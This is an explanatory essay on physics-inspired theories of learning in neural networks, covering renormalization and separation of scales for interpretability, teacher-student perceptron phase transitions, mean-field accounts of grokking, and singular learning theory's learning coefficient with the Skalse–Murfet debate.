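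If K starts at 1, it becomes 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. After four steps, each remaining magnet stands for a stretch of sixteen and barely affects the next one. This is another way to reach Ising's result for a row of magnets. Physicists call a quantity irrelevant if it shrinks under such steps and relevant if it grows. An effective theory keeps the relevant quantities and drops the others.

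The same procedure is harder on a square grid. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* notes that removing magnets there gives an exact description in which distant magnets interact directly. Deleting those long-range interactions makes the predictions inexact. Most of the skill lies in choosing which details to discard and in what order.

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin applied this idea to depth. They averaged over the neurons of one layer to get a description of the next, and found that the corrections to infinite width are relevant, meaning that they grow from layer to layer. Others treat the resolution of the input as the scale. In *Renormalization Redux* (January 2025), Greenspan and Vaintrob proposed using these methods to interpret AI systems. They counted at least three scales in a network (width, depth and some scale belonging to the data) and said they weren't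 sure how these were related.

For safety, the hope is that effective theories can guarantee that the details researchers ignore have little effect. Researchers who interpret a network always leave most of it out. *Is AI Physical?* quotes Vaintrob's view that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". The 2026 paper, which Vaintrob co-wrote, aims for a property called separation of scales, which means that once an observer knows the large-scale features, no change confined to the discarded details can alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount ε. This would limit how much dangerous behaviour could go unnoticed in parts of the network that an inspector had ignored. Present tools such as sparse autoencoders don't offer such a limit, because their training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't bound the effect of what they miss.

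The paper distinguishes coarse-graining that a network does by itself from coarse-graining that a researcher imposes. An image generator that turns noise into a picture fixes the overall composition before the textures, which is a natural ordering from coarse to fine. A sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary may split a general "scientist" feature into separate features for Einstein and Turing. This resembles a change of resolution, but nobody knows whether it follows an ordering that the network itself uses.

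One reader of the 2025 post doubted that the method would suit networks whose parts have specialised. The reader asked whether, given a record of all the chemistry inside a tiger, field theory could describe its tissues or only its overall thermodynamics. The reply compared networks to metals with impurities, where physicists can treat distant impurities as averaged noise and describe the nearest few individually. A researcher might similarly model one behaviour as a few specific circuits on top of a smooth background from all the others. The plan is plausible, and the reply presents it as a hope.

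The programme has so far produced little that anyone could use on a large model. *Renormalization Redux* cites experiments by David Berman and colleagues on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in which a renormalised theory predicted much better than the infinite-width limit it was meant to improve. The post warns that this result probably won't extend to networks that depend on feature learning, since simple Gaussian methods can also learn to read the digits. *Opportunity Space: Renormalization for AI Safety*, a call for research projects, invited work on comparing notions of scale in toy networks and on finding better features than sparse autoencoders do. It left safety guarantees and tests on large real systems to later programmes.

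The 2026 paper is an agenda that proposes tools but does not yet provide a finished one. Greenspan, Vaintrob and their co-authors expect rigorous separation of scales to appear first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They describe a strict limit on every discarded detail as the ideal, but think a weaker, probabilistic guarantee is reasonably achievable. Such a guarantee could be accurate for nearly all inputs and still fail for the few that matter most, just as the Gaussian approximation fails for a hundred coin flips that all come up heads.

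## Statistical mechanics applied to learning

In the late 1980s, physicists including Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida began applying statistical mechanics to networks that learn from examples. They wanted to know how well a typical network performs after learning from a given amount of data.

### From loss to free energy

The calculation starts from the posterior in the opening section and multiplies the average loss, here written L(w), by an inverse temperature β:

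p(w) = φ(w)·exp(−nβL(w)) / Z.

Physicists call this the Gibbs distribution and call Z, the total weight of all settings, the partition function. A β below 1 makes the fit matter less, and a very large β leaves only the settings that fit best.

Langevin sampling is gradient descent with a suitable amount of random noise added to every step. If it runs for long enough, it visits each setting with the frequency given by the Gibbs distribution. In the one-weight model with loss (w − 2)², a flat prior and nβ = 50, ordinary gradient descent settles at w = 2, while Langevin sampling keeps moving around 2, typically at a distance of 0.1.

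The free energy is F = −ln Z. For a region of weight space that has roughly constant loss L and holds a fraction V of the prior, it is

F = nβL − ln V.

The first term penalises poor fit and the second penalises a small region. In the opening section's example, region B had a thousand times the prior weight of region A but a loss 0.01 higher. With β = 1, their free energies are equal when 0.01n = ln 1,000, so most of the posterior weight moves from B to A at about 691 examples.

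That switch is gradual, but it becomes abrupt in large networks if the number of examples n and the number of weights N grow together at a fixed ratio α = n/N. Suppose the better-fitting of two regions is smaller by a factor of exp(0.5N), and its loss is lower by 0.25 per example. It becomes the more probable region when α exceeds 2. At α = 2.02 the odds in its favour are exp(0.005N), which is 1.6 to 1 for 100 weights and about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 for 10,000. In the limit of infinite N, any property that differs between the two regions jumps at α = 2. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, the kind that occurs when water boils.

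To find such transitions, physicists look for an order parameter, a single averaged quantity that distinguishes the regions, as magnetisation distinguishes aligned from disordered iron. They group weight settings by the value of the order parameter, calculate the free energy of each group, and pick the group with the lowest.

### A student that copies a teacher

The standard test case is a perceptron, which multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. One perceptron, the teacher, has fixed weights. Another, the student, is trained to find weights that reproduce the teacher's outputs on n random inputs.

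The order parameter is the overlap R, which is the student's weight times the teacher's, averaged over all N positions. Both sets of weights are scaled so that R is 1 when they are identical. If the weights are all ±1 and the student matches the teacher on 75 out of 100, then R = (75 − 25)/100 = 0.5.

The overlap R determines the student's error rate on new inputs. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) and *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) both give the calculation. R is the cosine of the angle θ between the student's and teacher's weight vectors, and only the part of an input that lies in the plane of those vectors affects their answers. The student and teacher disagree when that part falls in one of two wedges of angle θ. For random Gaussian inputs, every direction in the plane is equally likely, so the error rate is 2θ/2π, or θ/π. At R = 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees and the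 student is wrong a third of the time.

Suppose we pick a student at random from all those that agree with the teacher on every example. If the weights can take any real value, the statistical-mechanics equations give a typical error rate of about 34 per cent with one example per weight, 24 per cent with two, 14 per cent with four and 6 per cent with ten. When the number of examples per weight, α, is large, the error is close to 0.625/α, so doubling the data roughly halves it. The predicted error falls smoothly as examples are added, and the prediction contains no adjustable constants.

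### The jump for weights of ±1

The curve is very different if every weight must be +1 or −1. There are then 2ᴺ possible students, and we can count those that agree with the teacher on all αN examples. A student with error rate ε does so with probability (1 − ε)^(αN). Multiplying this probability by the number of students at each overlap gives the average count at that overlap. The table shows the logarithm of this average, divided by N, so an entry of 0.157 means about exp(0.157N) students, and a negative entry means we should expect none in a large network.

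| Overlap R | Error rate | Before any examples | After 1 example per weight | After 1.5 examples per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.347 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.562 | 0.157 | −0.046 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.423 | 0.131 | −0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.199 | 0.044 | −0.034 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples, about 10⁶⁸ students with an overlap near 0.5 fit the data on average. With 1,500 examples, the average number of wrong students that fit is less than one in a million. The probability that any exist can't be higher than that average, so almost certainly only the teacher's own weights fit. By about 1.448 examples per weight, the logarithm of the average number of wrong students that fit is negative at every overlap, which proves that perfect learning sets in no later than that.

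The actual transition comes earlier, because rare datasets inflate the average. If 99 datasets out of 100 leave one student and the hundredth leaves a million, the average is about 10,000, but the typical number is one. The typical case depends on the average of ln Z, which is much harder to calculate than the logarithm of the average of Z.

Heavy noise removes this difficulty. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* explains that when β is very small, the overlap R is the only order parameter, and the free energy per weight is αβ·ε(R) minus the logarithm in the third column of the table. The perfect student has a free energy of zero, which becomes the lowest value when αβ reaches about 1.70.

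Physicists used the replica method for the case without noise. It starts from the identity that ln Z is the limit of (Zᵐ − 1)/m as m goes to zero. When m is a whole number, Zᵐ is the partition function of m copies of the student that all learn from the same data, and physicists can calculate its average. They then set m to zero in a formula derived only for whole numbers, a step with no general justification. In 1990 Géza Györgyi applied this method to the ±1 perceptron. The method puts the jump at about 1.245 examples per weight, and solving the replica equations numerically confirms the figure. Just below the jump, a typical student that fits all the data has an overlap of about 0.69 and is wrong about 26 per cent of the time, while just above it the error is zero.

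Until about 1.49 examples per weight, the free energy still has a second minimum where the student overlaps poorly with the teacher, and a noisy search that starts from random weights tends to get stuck there. *The Dynamics of a Genetic Algorithm for a Simple Learning Problem* notes that a search may miss the teacher's weights even when no other weights fit the examples. The Gibbs distribution describes which weights the data determine, but an algorithm may not be able to find them.

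### Physics first, proof later

The replica method can give wrong answers. Gardner and Derrida first used it to estimate how many random labels a perceptron with ±1 weights can memorise, and got 4/π, or about 1.27 per weight. This is impossible, because N weights have only 2ᴺ possible settings, too few to produce most of the 2^(1.27N) possible labellings. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard corrected the estimate to about 0.83, still without a proof.

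Later proofs have confirmed the teacher-student results. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) traces the model to Gardner and Derrida and describes these proofs. One covers the optimal learner, whose prior beliefs about the teacher are correct. It uses an interpolation argument, which connects the hard problem to a simpler one by a continuous path and shows that both have the same free energy. Jean Barbier and colleagues published a proof of this kind in 2019, about 30 years after the physicists' calculations, and it includes the jump for ±1 weights. Another proof covers students trained by minimising a convex loss, which has no misleading local minima. The 2022 paper extends the model to more than two classes and finds a first-order jump there too.

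This result is the clearest case in learning theory of physicists finding an answer that mathematicians later confirmed. It depended on an idealized problem, with random inputs and a teacher of exactly the same form as the student.

### Grokking and the mean-field calculation

Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network quickly memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly improves on them. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in networks that learned small arithmetic tasks. The usual example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, 5 + 4 = 2.

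*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) shows that a network with one hidden layer can grok modular addition, and gives formulas for weights that solve it. Each neuron adds one weight for the first number, n, and one for the second, m, then squares the result. If the weights follow cosine waves, the square contains 2·cos(a)·cos(b), where a and b are angles proportional to n and m. This product equals cos(a + b) + cos(a − b), and the first term depends only on n + m. Because cosine repeats after a full turn, sums that are equal in clock arithmetic give the same value. Combining many neurons cancels the unwanted terms.

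*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) uses mean-field theory to derive such waves from the Gibbs distribution. Mean-field theory replaces the influence of the rest of a system on one part with an average. In *Mean field sequence an introduction*, Vaintrob and Greenspan compare a neuron to a neighbourhood bakery, which depends on the economy but hardly affects it. They also trained a wide two-layer network on a simple task, then trained 2,048 single neurons separately, each against the finished network. Together, these neurons formed the same clover-shaped cloud of weights as the original network, with very similar loss.

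The calculation for modular addition goes round a loop. Assume that some fraction of the target is still unlearned. That fraction determines the probability distribution of one neuron's weights, the distribution determines the output of the whole network, and the output determines how much is unlearned. The answer has to equal the fraction assumed at the start. The order parameter is Φ, the squared strength of a wave in the neuron's weights. For a clock with p hours, where p is a prime number, minus the logarithm of the probability of Φ is p times

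Φ − cΦ² + γΦ³/3.

The first term penalizes nonzero weights. The second rewards reducing the error, and c grows as the noise falls and shrinks as the network learns. The third, in which γ is a constant, stops the weights from growing without limit. When c is small, the lowest point is at Φ = 0, where the neuron has learned nothing about the task. When c reaches 2√(γ/3), a second minimum away from zero becomes equally deep.

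In the numerical solution for p = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the transition begins when the noise variance falls to about 0.227. Some neurons then move to the second minimum, as droplets form in a vapour. Each neuron that moves reduces the error and so lowers c, which keeps the two minima almost level, and the neurons remain split between them until the variance reaches about 0.175. The error falls by about 30 per cent over this range. Below a variance of about 0.175, nearly every neuron carries a wave.

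### How well the prediction has been tested

Vaintrob and Greenspan describe this result as a complete explanation, "experimentally verified to extremely high precision", that predicts the fraction of the data at which the transition happens. The 2023 paper supports a weaker claim. In its version of modular addition, the network is trained on all p² pairs, so there is no such fraction to predict and there are no unseen pairs to generalise to. Rubin and colleagues solved their equations numerically and noted that the waves agree with Gromov's experiments, but they reported no sampling experiment of their own on this task. They also chose an unusual weight penalty to make the mathematics separate, though an approximate treatment of a more natural penalty gave similar qualitative results.

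Rubin and colleagues ran the sampling test on a different task. The teacher takes 150 random inputs, combines them into one number z, and outputs z − 0.3(z³ − 3z). The student has 700 neurons and 3,000 examples. The theory predicts a transition, where the student begins to learn the cubic term, when a certain combination of width, data, input size and noise equals about 30.2. For these sizes, that means a noise variance of 0.18. They trained 200 networks with Langevin sampling for 360,000 passes through the data, then repeated this at other sizes. The students began to learn the cubic term at about the predicted noise, and the transition grew sharper as the networks and data grew.

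As the networks grew, the measured distribution of neurons also approached the calculated curve, including its rare neurons aligned with the teacher, though visible discrepancies remained near the transition. The paper shows this in graphs and gives no overall figure for the error. The experiments used variances of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, so the measurements alone place the transition only somewhere between 0.15 and 0.2. The agreement is good for a theory with no adjustable parameters, but far from extremely precise. The cubic term also appeared with about 5,000 examples, whereas the Gaussian infinite-width theory requires half a million.

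Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to grokking as people usually observe it. With only 600 examples, networks of 700 neurons showed a long plateau in test loss followed by a sharp drop, while much wider networks did not learn the cubic part. Rubin and colleagues suggest watching for outlying neurons as a sign that a model is close to such a change, which could give warning of a new ability, but they didn't test this.

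Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether grokking behaves like a phase transition in small transformers, the type of network used in language models. They treated p as the system size and varied it, since a true transition should sharpen as the system grows. Their order parameter compares the variation in the network's internal activity along its five strongest directions with the variation along all the others. For each p, they trained 50 networks at each of several training fractions, meaning the share of all pairs that the network sees in training.

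Curves for different p crossed near a common training fraction, about 0.39 in the first set of experiments and 0.42 in a denser set with p up to 397. The variation between networks peaked near the transition, and the peak kept growing with p, as it should for a true transition. A curve that levels off fitted much worse, although Bi and colleagues tried only one simple curve of that kind, and the denser comparison covers six values of p. Bi and colleagues could not tell whether the transition is first-order. One statistic suggested that it is at the two largest sizes, but the 50 networks didn't split into the two groups expected at a first-order transition. Their transformers differ from the two-layer networks in the mean-field paper, so their results neither confirm nor refute that paper's calculation.

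Rubin and colleagues also argued, as a side result, that a network confined to the Gaussian limit needs on the order of p² examples to learn addition modulo p, or practically the whole addition table. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved a different form of this result. Early in training, while a network still behaves almost linearly in its weights, it can't do well on modular addition without seeing at least a constant fraction of all pairs.

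The Gibbs distribution doesn't determine how long the delay lasts, because it describes a network that has reached equilibrium. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) analyzes training itself and explains how neurons that each handle one frequency combine into a full solution. Vaintrob has used the mean-field result as evidence against applying singular learning theory to this task.

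### Attention heads

*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) extended the approach to attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine how much each position in a text draws on the others. In place of exact solutions, it predicted only how the amount of data needed scales with quantities such as width and input size.

Rubin and colleagues start with q, the probability that a random network drawn from the prior already computes something close to the target. Each example can raise the odds of a good network by only a limited factor, so the number of examples must be at least roughly −ln q times a constant that depends on the noise. If q is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the constant is about 1, learning takes at least about 1,000 examples. The quantity −ln q plays the role of an energy, which they estimate by comparing a few candidate patterns. The neurons may stay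 as they were in the random network, they may all amplify one useful direction, or a few may specialise in it. Rubin and colleagues expect to see the pattern with the lowest energy.

The method reproduces the exponents of several known results, and the paper reports that experiments on two- and three-layer networks, convolutional networks and attention heads support its new predictions. The paper describes the method as heuristic, calls these architectures toys, and leaves open the case of transformers in general. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 attention heads each, and its developers trained it on ordinary text by a procedure that doesn't sample from the Gibbs distribution. Even if the scaling arguments applied to such a model, they would give how much data it typically needs to learn a pattern, and would not bound what it does with an unusual request.

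## Singular learning theory: what its theorems say

Sumio Watanabe proved the main results of singular learning theory using algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, and other researchers later looked for the predicted effects in trained networks. Physicists, by contrast, calculated the perceptron's learning curve long before anyone proved it correct. Like statistical mechanics, singular learning theory uses free energy, but it keeps the size of the model fixed while the amount of data grows without limit.

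### Why neural networks are singular

Much of classical statistics assumes a regular model. In a regular model, different parameter settings give different predictions, and a small change to any parameter or combination of parameters changes the predictions by a proportionate amount. A straight line with an adjustable slope and height is regular. A singular model breaks at least one of these two conditions.

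A network with a single hidden unit can compute a·tanh(bx), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that is zero at zero. The output is zero for every input x if a = 0 or b = 0, so the settings that give the zero function form a cross in the plane of a and b. At the centre of the cross, changing either a or b alone leaves the output at zero, but changing both does not.

A model can also be singular when every parameter setting gives a different prediction. If the prediction is w³, moving the parameter w from 0 to 0.01 changes the prediction by only one millionth, so the two settings are very hard to tell apart from data.

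In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, uses "degeneracy" to mean a way of changing the parameters without changing the function. Some degeneracies are uninteresting, such as doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and halving its output weights. This never changes the function, so a theorist could remove the freedom by describing the network with fewer numbers. Murfet is more interested in degeneracies that differ between solutions, as the centre of the cross differs from its arms, because they can lead Bayesian learning to favour some solutions over others.

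### The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient λ measures how much room there is around a solution. Choose a tolerance t and let V(t) be the volume of the settings near the solution whose loss is within t of its loss, with the prior φ(w) as the measure of volume. As t shrinks towards zero,

V(t) ≈ c · tᵞ · (ln 1/t)ᵐ⁻¹, with the exponent γ = λ,

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is usually 1. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings remain acceptable even when the tolerance is strict.

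Four simple losses, each with its minimum at zero, show how this works. Assume a flat prior.

- For w², the loss is below t when w lies between −√t and √t. This interval has length 2·t^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- For w⁴, the interval runs from −t^(1/4) to t^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.
- For w₁² + … + w_d², where the data determine all d parameters, the settings form a d-dimensional ball of radius √t. Its volume is proportional to t^(d/2), so λ = d/2.
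- For w₁²w₂², with both weights between −1 and 1, the settings form a thickened cross. At a given w₁ larger than √t, w₂ must lie within √t/|w₁| of zero. Adding up over all w₁ gives an area of 4√t·(1 + ½·ln(1/t)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

| Loss | Volume at t = 10⁻⁴ | Volume at t = 10⁻⁸ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.0003 | 0.00000003 | 1 |
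| w₁²w₂² | 0.22 | 0.0041 | 1/2, with a logarithm |

The single tanh unit learning the zero function belongs in the last row, because its loss near a = b = 0 is proportional to a²b². It has two parameters but the same λ as a model with one parameter that the data determine. Murfet's example is a loss that is a sum of eight squares in a model with ten parameters, where λ is 8/2 = 4 because the other two parameters do not affect the loss.

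Most losses are more complicated, so Watanabe's general method uses resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees that, near any solution, we can choose new coordinates u₁, …, u_d that make the loss a product of powers u₁^k₁·u₂^k₂·…, up to a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates scales volume by a similar product with powers h₁, …, h_d. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of (h + 1)/k over all coordinates and all the patches needed to cover the solution. For example, substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns w₁² + w₂² into u²(1 + v²) and scales area by |u|. Here k = 2 and h = 1, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with the table.

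### The free-energy formula

The posterior weights each setting by exp(−n × loss), so settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n count for almost nothing. The total weight near a solution with loss L is therefore roughly exp(−nL)·V(1/n), and minus the logarithm of this weight is the free energy. Watanabe's theorem makes the argument exact:

F(n) = nL + λ·ln n − (m − 1)·ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

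For a loss of w², the weight is √(π/n), or about 0.018 at n = 10,000. For w⁴, it is about 1.81/n^(1/4), or 0.18. At this n, the w⁴ solution (λ = 1/4) has about ten times the weight of the equally accurate w² solution (λ = 1/2), and the ratio grows as n^(1/4).

When the data determine all d parameters, the formula gives nL + (d/2)·ln n. This expression is the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since the 1970s. It penalises a model for each parameter. In a singular model, λ can be far below d/2, so counting parameters overstates the penalty.

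In the earlier examples with two regions of fixed volume, the difference in volume added a constant, such as ln 1,000, to the free energy. Murfet stresses that a region's overall size still contributes only a constant here. The term λ·ln n measures how much volume the posterior loses as more data restrict it to parameters that fit more precisely.

A related theorem gives a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data when the model can represent the true distribution exactly. The learner averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. Its expected loss on the next example equals the expected increase in free energy from adding that example. The excess over the loss that no learner could avoid is about λ/n, because the λ ln n term in the free energy grows by λ(ln(n + 1) − ln n) ≈ λ/n. With λ = 2.5 and 1,000 examples, the excess is about 0.0025.

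### A simple solution wins first and loses later

Suppose a network has two kinds of solution: A, with a loss of 0.50 and λ = 2, and B, with a loss of 0.45 and λ = 10. We ignore the remainders and assume both multiplicities are 1.

| Examples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.2 | 91.1 | 7 × 10¹³ to 1 for A |
| 1,000 | 513.8 | 519.1 | 190 to 1 for A |
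| 1,250 | 639.3 | 633.8 | 230 to 1 for B |
| 2,000 | 1,015.2 | 976.0 | 10¹⁷ to 1 for B |

Solution B has a larger penalty for precision, and its better fit outweighs the difference only after about 1,124 examples. Between 1,000 and 1,250 examples, nearly all the probability moves from A to B.

Murfet considers this the main lesson of the theory. In a regular model, the posterior gradually narrows to a bell curve around one setting. In a singular model, it can jump between solutions that work in different ways, from a simpler one to a more complex but more accurate one. He also warns that the theorem doesn't guarantee jumps at any particular amount of data, because it leaves the remainder unknown. In the example, if the remainder is larger by 10 for B, the switch happens at about 1,354 examples instead of 1,124.

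### What the theorems assume

The formula describes Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. Murfet said on AXRP that the expectation of similar stages in training was not rigorously justified and would have to be tested by experiment.

The theorems also require the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces it exactly near every point. ReLU has a corner at zero, so a ReLU network's loss need not be analytic. A smooth function can closely approximate ReLU, but substituting it may change how the posterior behaves in the limit. For the loss w₁²w₂², the region within 0.1 of the cross's centre in both directions covers 1 per cent of the square but holds 42 per cent of the near-optimal area at t = 10⁻⁶ and 69 per cent at t = 10⁻¹². Its share tends slowly to 100 per cent as t shrinks. If the loss is instead the smaller of |w₁| and |w₂|, which has corners, the near-optimal settings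 again form a cross, but the centre's share stays at about 10 per cent however small t becomes. The conclusion that highly singular points eventually dominate therefore depends on smoothness.

The most important assumption is that the data grow without limit while the model stays the same. By contrast, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion word fragments, fewer than two per parameter. Even in a tiny model, the limiting value of λ can be misleading. If the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w², the second term is larger very close to zero, so λ = 1/2. But the first term is larger at distances above 0.01, and with far fewer than about 100 million examples the posterior behaves as if λ were 1/4. An arbitrarily small change to the loss can therefore change λ, even if no realistic amount of data would be enough to detect it.

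*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes a similar point by comparing the theory to the harmonic oscillator, the physicist's model of a mass on a spring. Under certain assumptions, every physical system behaves like an oscillator in some limit, but real systems are not always near that limit. Murfet thinks experiments, rather than theoretical arguments, have to settle whether the limit is a good guide for a given network.

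### Skalse's objection

A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 data points will probably be useless on new points, yet a neural network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits does well on new ones. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepted Watanabe's theorems but denied that they explain this difference. Explanations based on the theorems had also assumed that a solution with low λ computes a simple function, and he argued that nothing in the mathematics supports this assumption.

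He offered a model with 15 parameters that produces polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃·x + θ₄θ₅θ₆·x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀·x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅·x⁴.

Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lowest λ of the natural solutions, because he thought the parameters could move in more directions around it without changing the function. If so, the model would be biased toward a complicated function over a simple one.

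We can check this with the rules above. Assume a squared-error loss and at least five different inputs, so that the data determine all five coefficients. If the true function is zero, the loss near a solution behaves like the sum of the squares of the coefficients:

θ₁² + (θ₂θ₃)² + (θ₄θ₅θ₆)² + (θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀)² + (θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅)².

No parameter appears in more than one term, so the terms' learning coefficients add. Each term has λ = 1/2, because a product of squares such as w₁²w₂² has the same exponent as w² and differs only in logarithmic factors. The total for the five terms is 5/2.

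If the true function is x⁴, the last term becomes (θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ − 1)². Its five parameters must be nonzero, and changing any one of them changes the product in proportion, so this term also has λ = 1/2 and the total is again 5/2. Only the multiplicity differs, reaching 11 for the zero function and 7 for x⁴. The extra logarithms lower the free energy of the zero function, so in the limit they slightly favour the simpler function.

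The post's data are a single point, x = 1 and y = 1, which the zero function doesn't fit. With only that point, the loss depends on the sum of the five coefficients. Changing θ₁ always changes this sum in proportion, so λ = 1/2 at every solution, including x⁴ and the constant function 1. The example therefore fails under either reading. Murfet counted the free parameters in a reply to an earlier version of the post and wrote that he wasn't sure which function had the lower λ. His descriptions leave ten parameters free in both cases.

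The objection still holds, because a model with one weight can do what Skalse wanted. Suppose the training inputs are all positive, and the model outputs w(w − 1)² for every positive input and w·g(x) for every negative input, where g is some complicated function. The training loss is w²(w − 1)⁴, which is zero at w = 0 and at w = 1. At w = 0 the output is zero everywhere and λ = 1/2. At w = 1 the output is zero on positive inputs and g on negative ones, and λ = 1/4. After 10,000 examples, the posterior favours the complicated function by about ten to one, although both functions fit the training data equally well.

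### What Skalse and Murfet agreed

In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet accepted that such models exist. He attributed the disagreement to two kinds of complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes a function, and it doesn't depend on any particular network. The learning coefficient λ measures how much more information it takes to refine a solution within a given model. Halving the tolerated loss cuts the volume of acceptable parameter settings by a factor of about 2^λ, so specifying one takes about λ more bits. For the polynomial model this is 2.5 bits per halving, whether the target is zero or x⁴.

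Skalse replied that this was his point. A learner's inductive bias depends on its prior and on the map from parameters to functions, and he held that the theory abstracts away from both. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ is calculated from that map, the prior and the true distribution. He added that λ/n does describe generalisation, though for Bayesian learners with unlimited data, which is not what practitioners usually measure.

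The theorems of singular learning theory hold for every map that meets their assumptions, so they can't distinguish a neural network from a badly designed polynomial model. But calculating λ for a particular network and target uses the map, and the answer can be large or small.

Murfet then separated two questions that people had been treating as one. The first question is how any model with far more parameters than it needs can generalise well, when classical criteria penalise every parameter. Murfet thought the theory came close to answering this, apart from doubts about infinite data, gradient descent and some technical conditions. Skalse agreed, though he found the question less mysterious than Murfet did. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. Murfet conceded that the theory doesn't answer this, and Skalse wrote that he could not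 have described his own criticism better.

Murfet and Skalse still disagreed somewhat about how much progress the theory makes on the harder question. Murfet cited a formula of Watanabe's, which says that a setting drawn at random from the posterior has an average loss on new data of approximately L + (λ + ν)/n. Here ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the posterior's loss on individual examples varies. The question then becomes why networks have low L, λ and ν on natural data. Skalse accepted that this is a real reduction but preferred to study the map from parameters to functions directly. He argues that randomly chosen parameters produce simple functions exponentially more often than complicated ones, and that training roughly resembles choosing at random among the settings that fit the data.

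A commenter pointed out a gap in that explanation too. The general theorem behind it gives an upper limit on how often a complicated function can turn up, and the limit applies equally to polynomial models that generalise badly. The explanation still lacks a demonstration that neural networks come closer to the limit than other models.

Another reply gave a reason to expect λ and simplicity to go together in neural networks. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is a chain of straight segments joined at kinks. If two neighbouring segments line up, the kink between them disappears, and its unit can move the kink anywhere along the combined segment without changing the function. Simpler functions leave more units free in this way. Skalse thought this was probably true of neural networks, and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity there, but he maintained that this is an additional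 fact about networks that someone has to establish.

Murfet also admitted that he had met people who believed the theory had solved the harder question, and that some popular explanations had encouraged this belief. He thought the theory was most promising for understanding phase transitions and how structure emerges during training, and Skalse agreed that it might help there.

### Which values are known

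Murfet said in 2023 that the theory had few results about neural networks: old values for tanh networks, newer bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and forthcoming work by Miki Aoyagi on deep linear networks. Aoyagi's work has since appeared, along with her exact value for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

Even for linear networks, λ can be hard to guess by counting the weights that must be zero. Consider a network that multiplies two inputs by a 2 × 2 weight matrix B and then by another, A, and has to learn the zero function. Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula gives exactly λ = 3/2. Solutions where A is zero and B is invertible suggest λ = 2, because the data fix the four weights of A. The smaller value comes from solutions where A ignores one of the two hidden units but still uses the other. Near these solutions, the loss is approximately |b₁|² + s²|b₂|², where b₁ and b₂ are the rows of B in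 suitable coordinates and s measures how much A still uses the second unit. The first term contributes 2/2 to λ and the second contributes 1/2.

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, proved an upper bound on λ for networks with an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer. The bound holds for a wide range of smooth activation functions. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true function exactly. For polynomial activations, it covers only the case where the true function needs no hidden units.

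Kurumadani explains the bound as a shopping problem. For a network with one input and one output, the budget is the number of input weights in the hidden units that the target doesn't need. The prices are the powers of x in the activation function's expansion, so for tanh there is one item at each of the prices 1, 3, 5 and so on. The shopper buys the cheapest items first and may buy fractions of items, but can't buy more items than the unneeded units have output weights. These units add at most half the number of items bought to λ, and each weight of a needed unit adds another 1/2 to the bound. If some units are needed, the unneeded ones can also become copies of them. The prices are then 2, 3, 4 and so on, and the bound is the lower of the two totals.

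For a tanh network with four hidden units and eight weights, the rule gives:

| Hidden units the target needs | Upper bound on λ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 4 |

As Skalse's critics expected, λ is lower when a smaller network could have produced the target. This result covers one family of small networks, and "simple" here means needing few hidden units, not having a short program.

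The bound matches the known values when there is one input, but it can be too high when there are more. For the linear network with two 2 × 2 matrices, it gives 2, while the exact value is 3/2. No comparable formula exists for a transformer.

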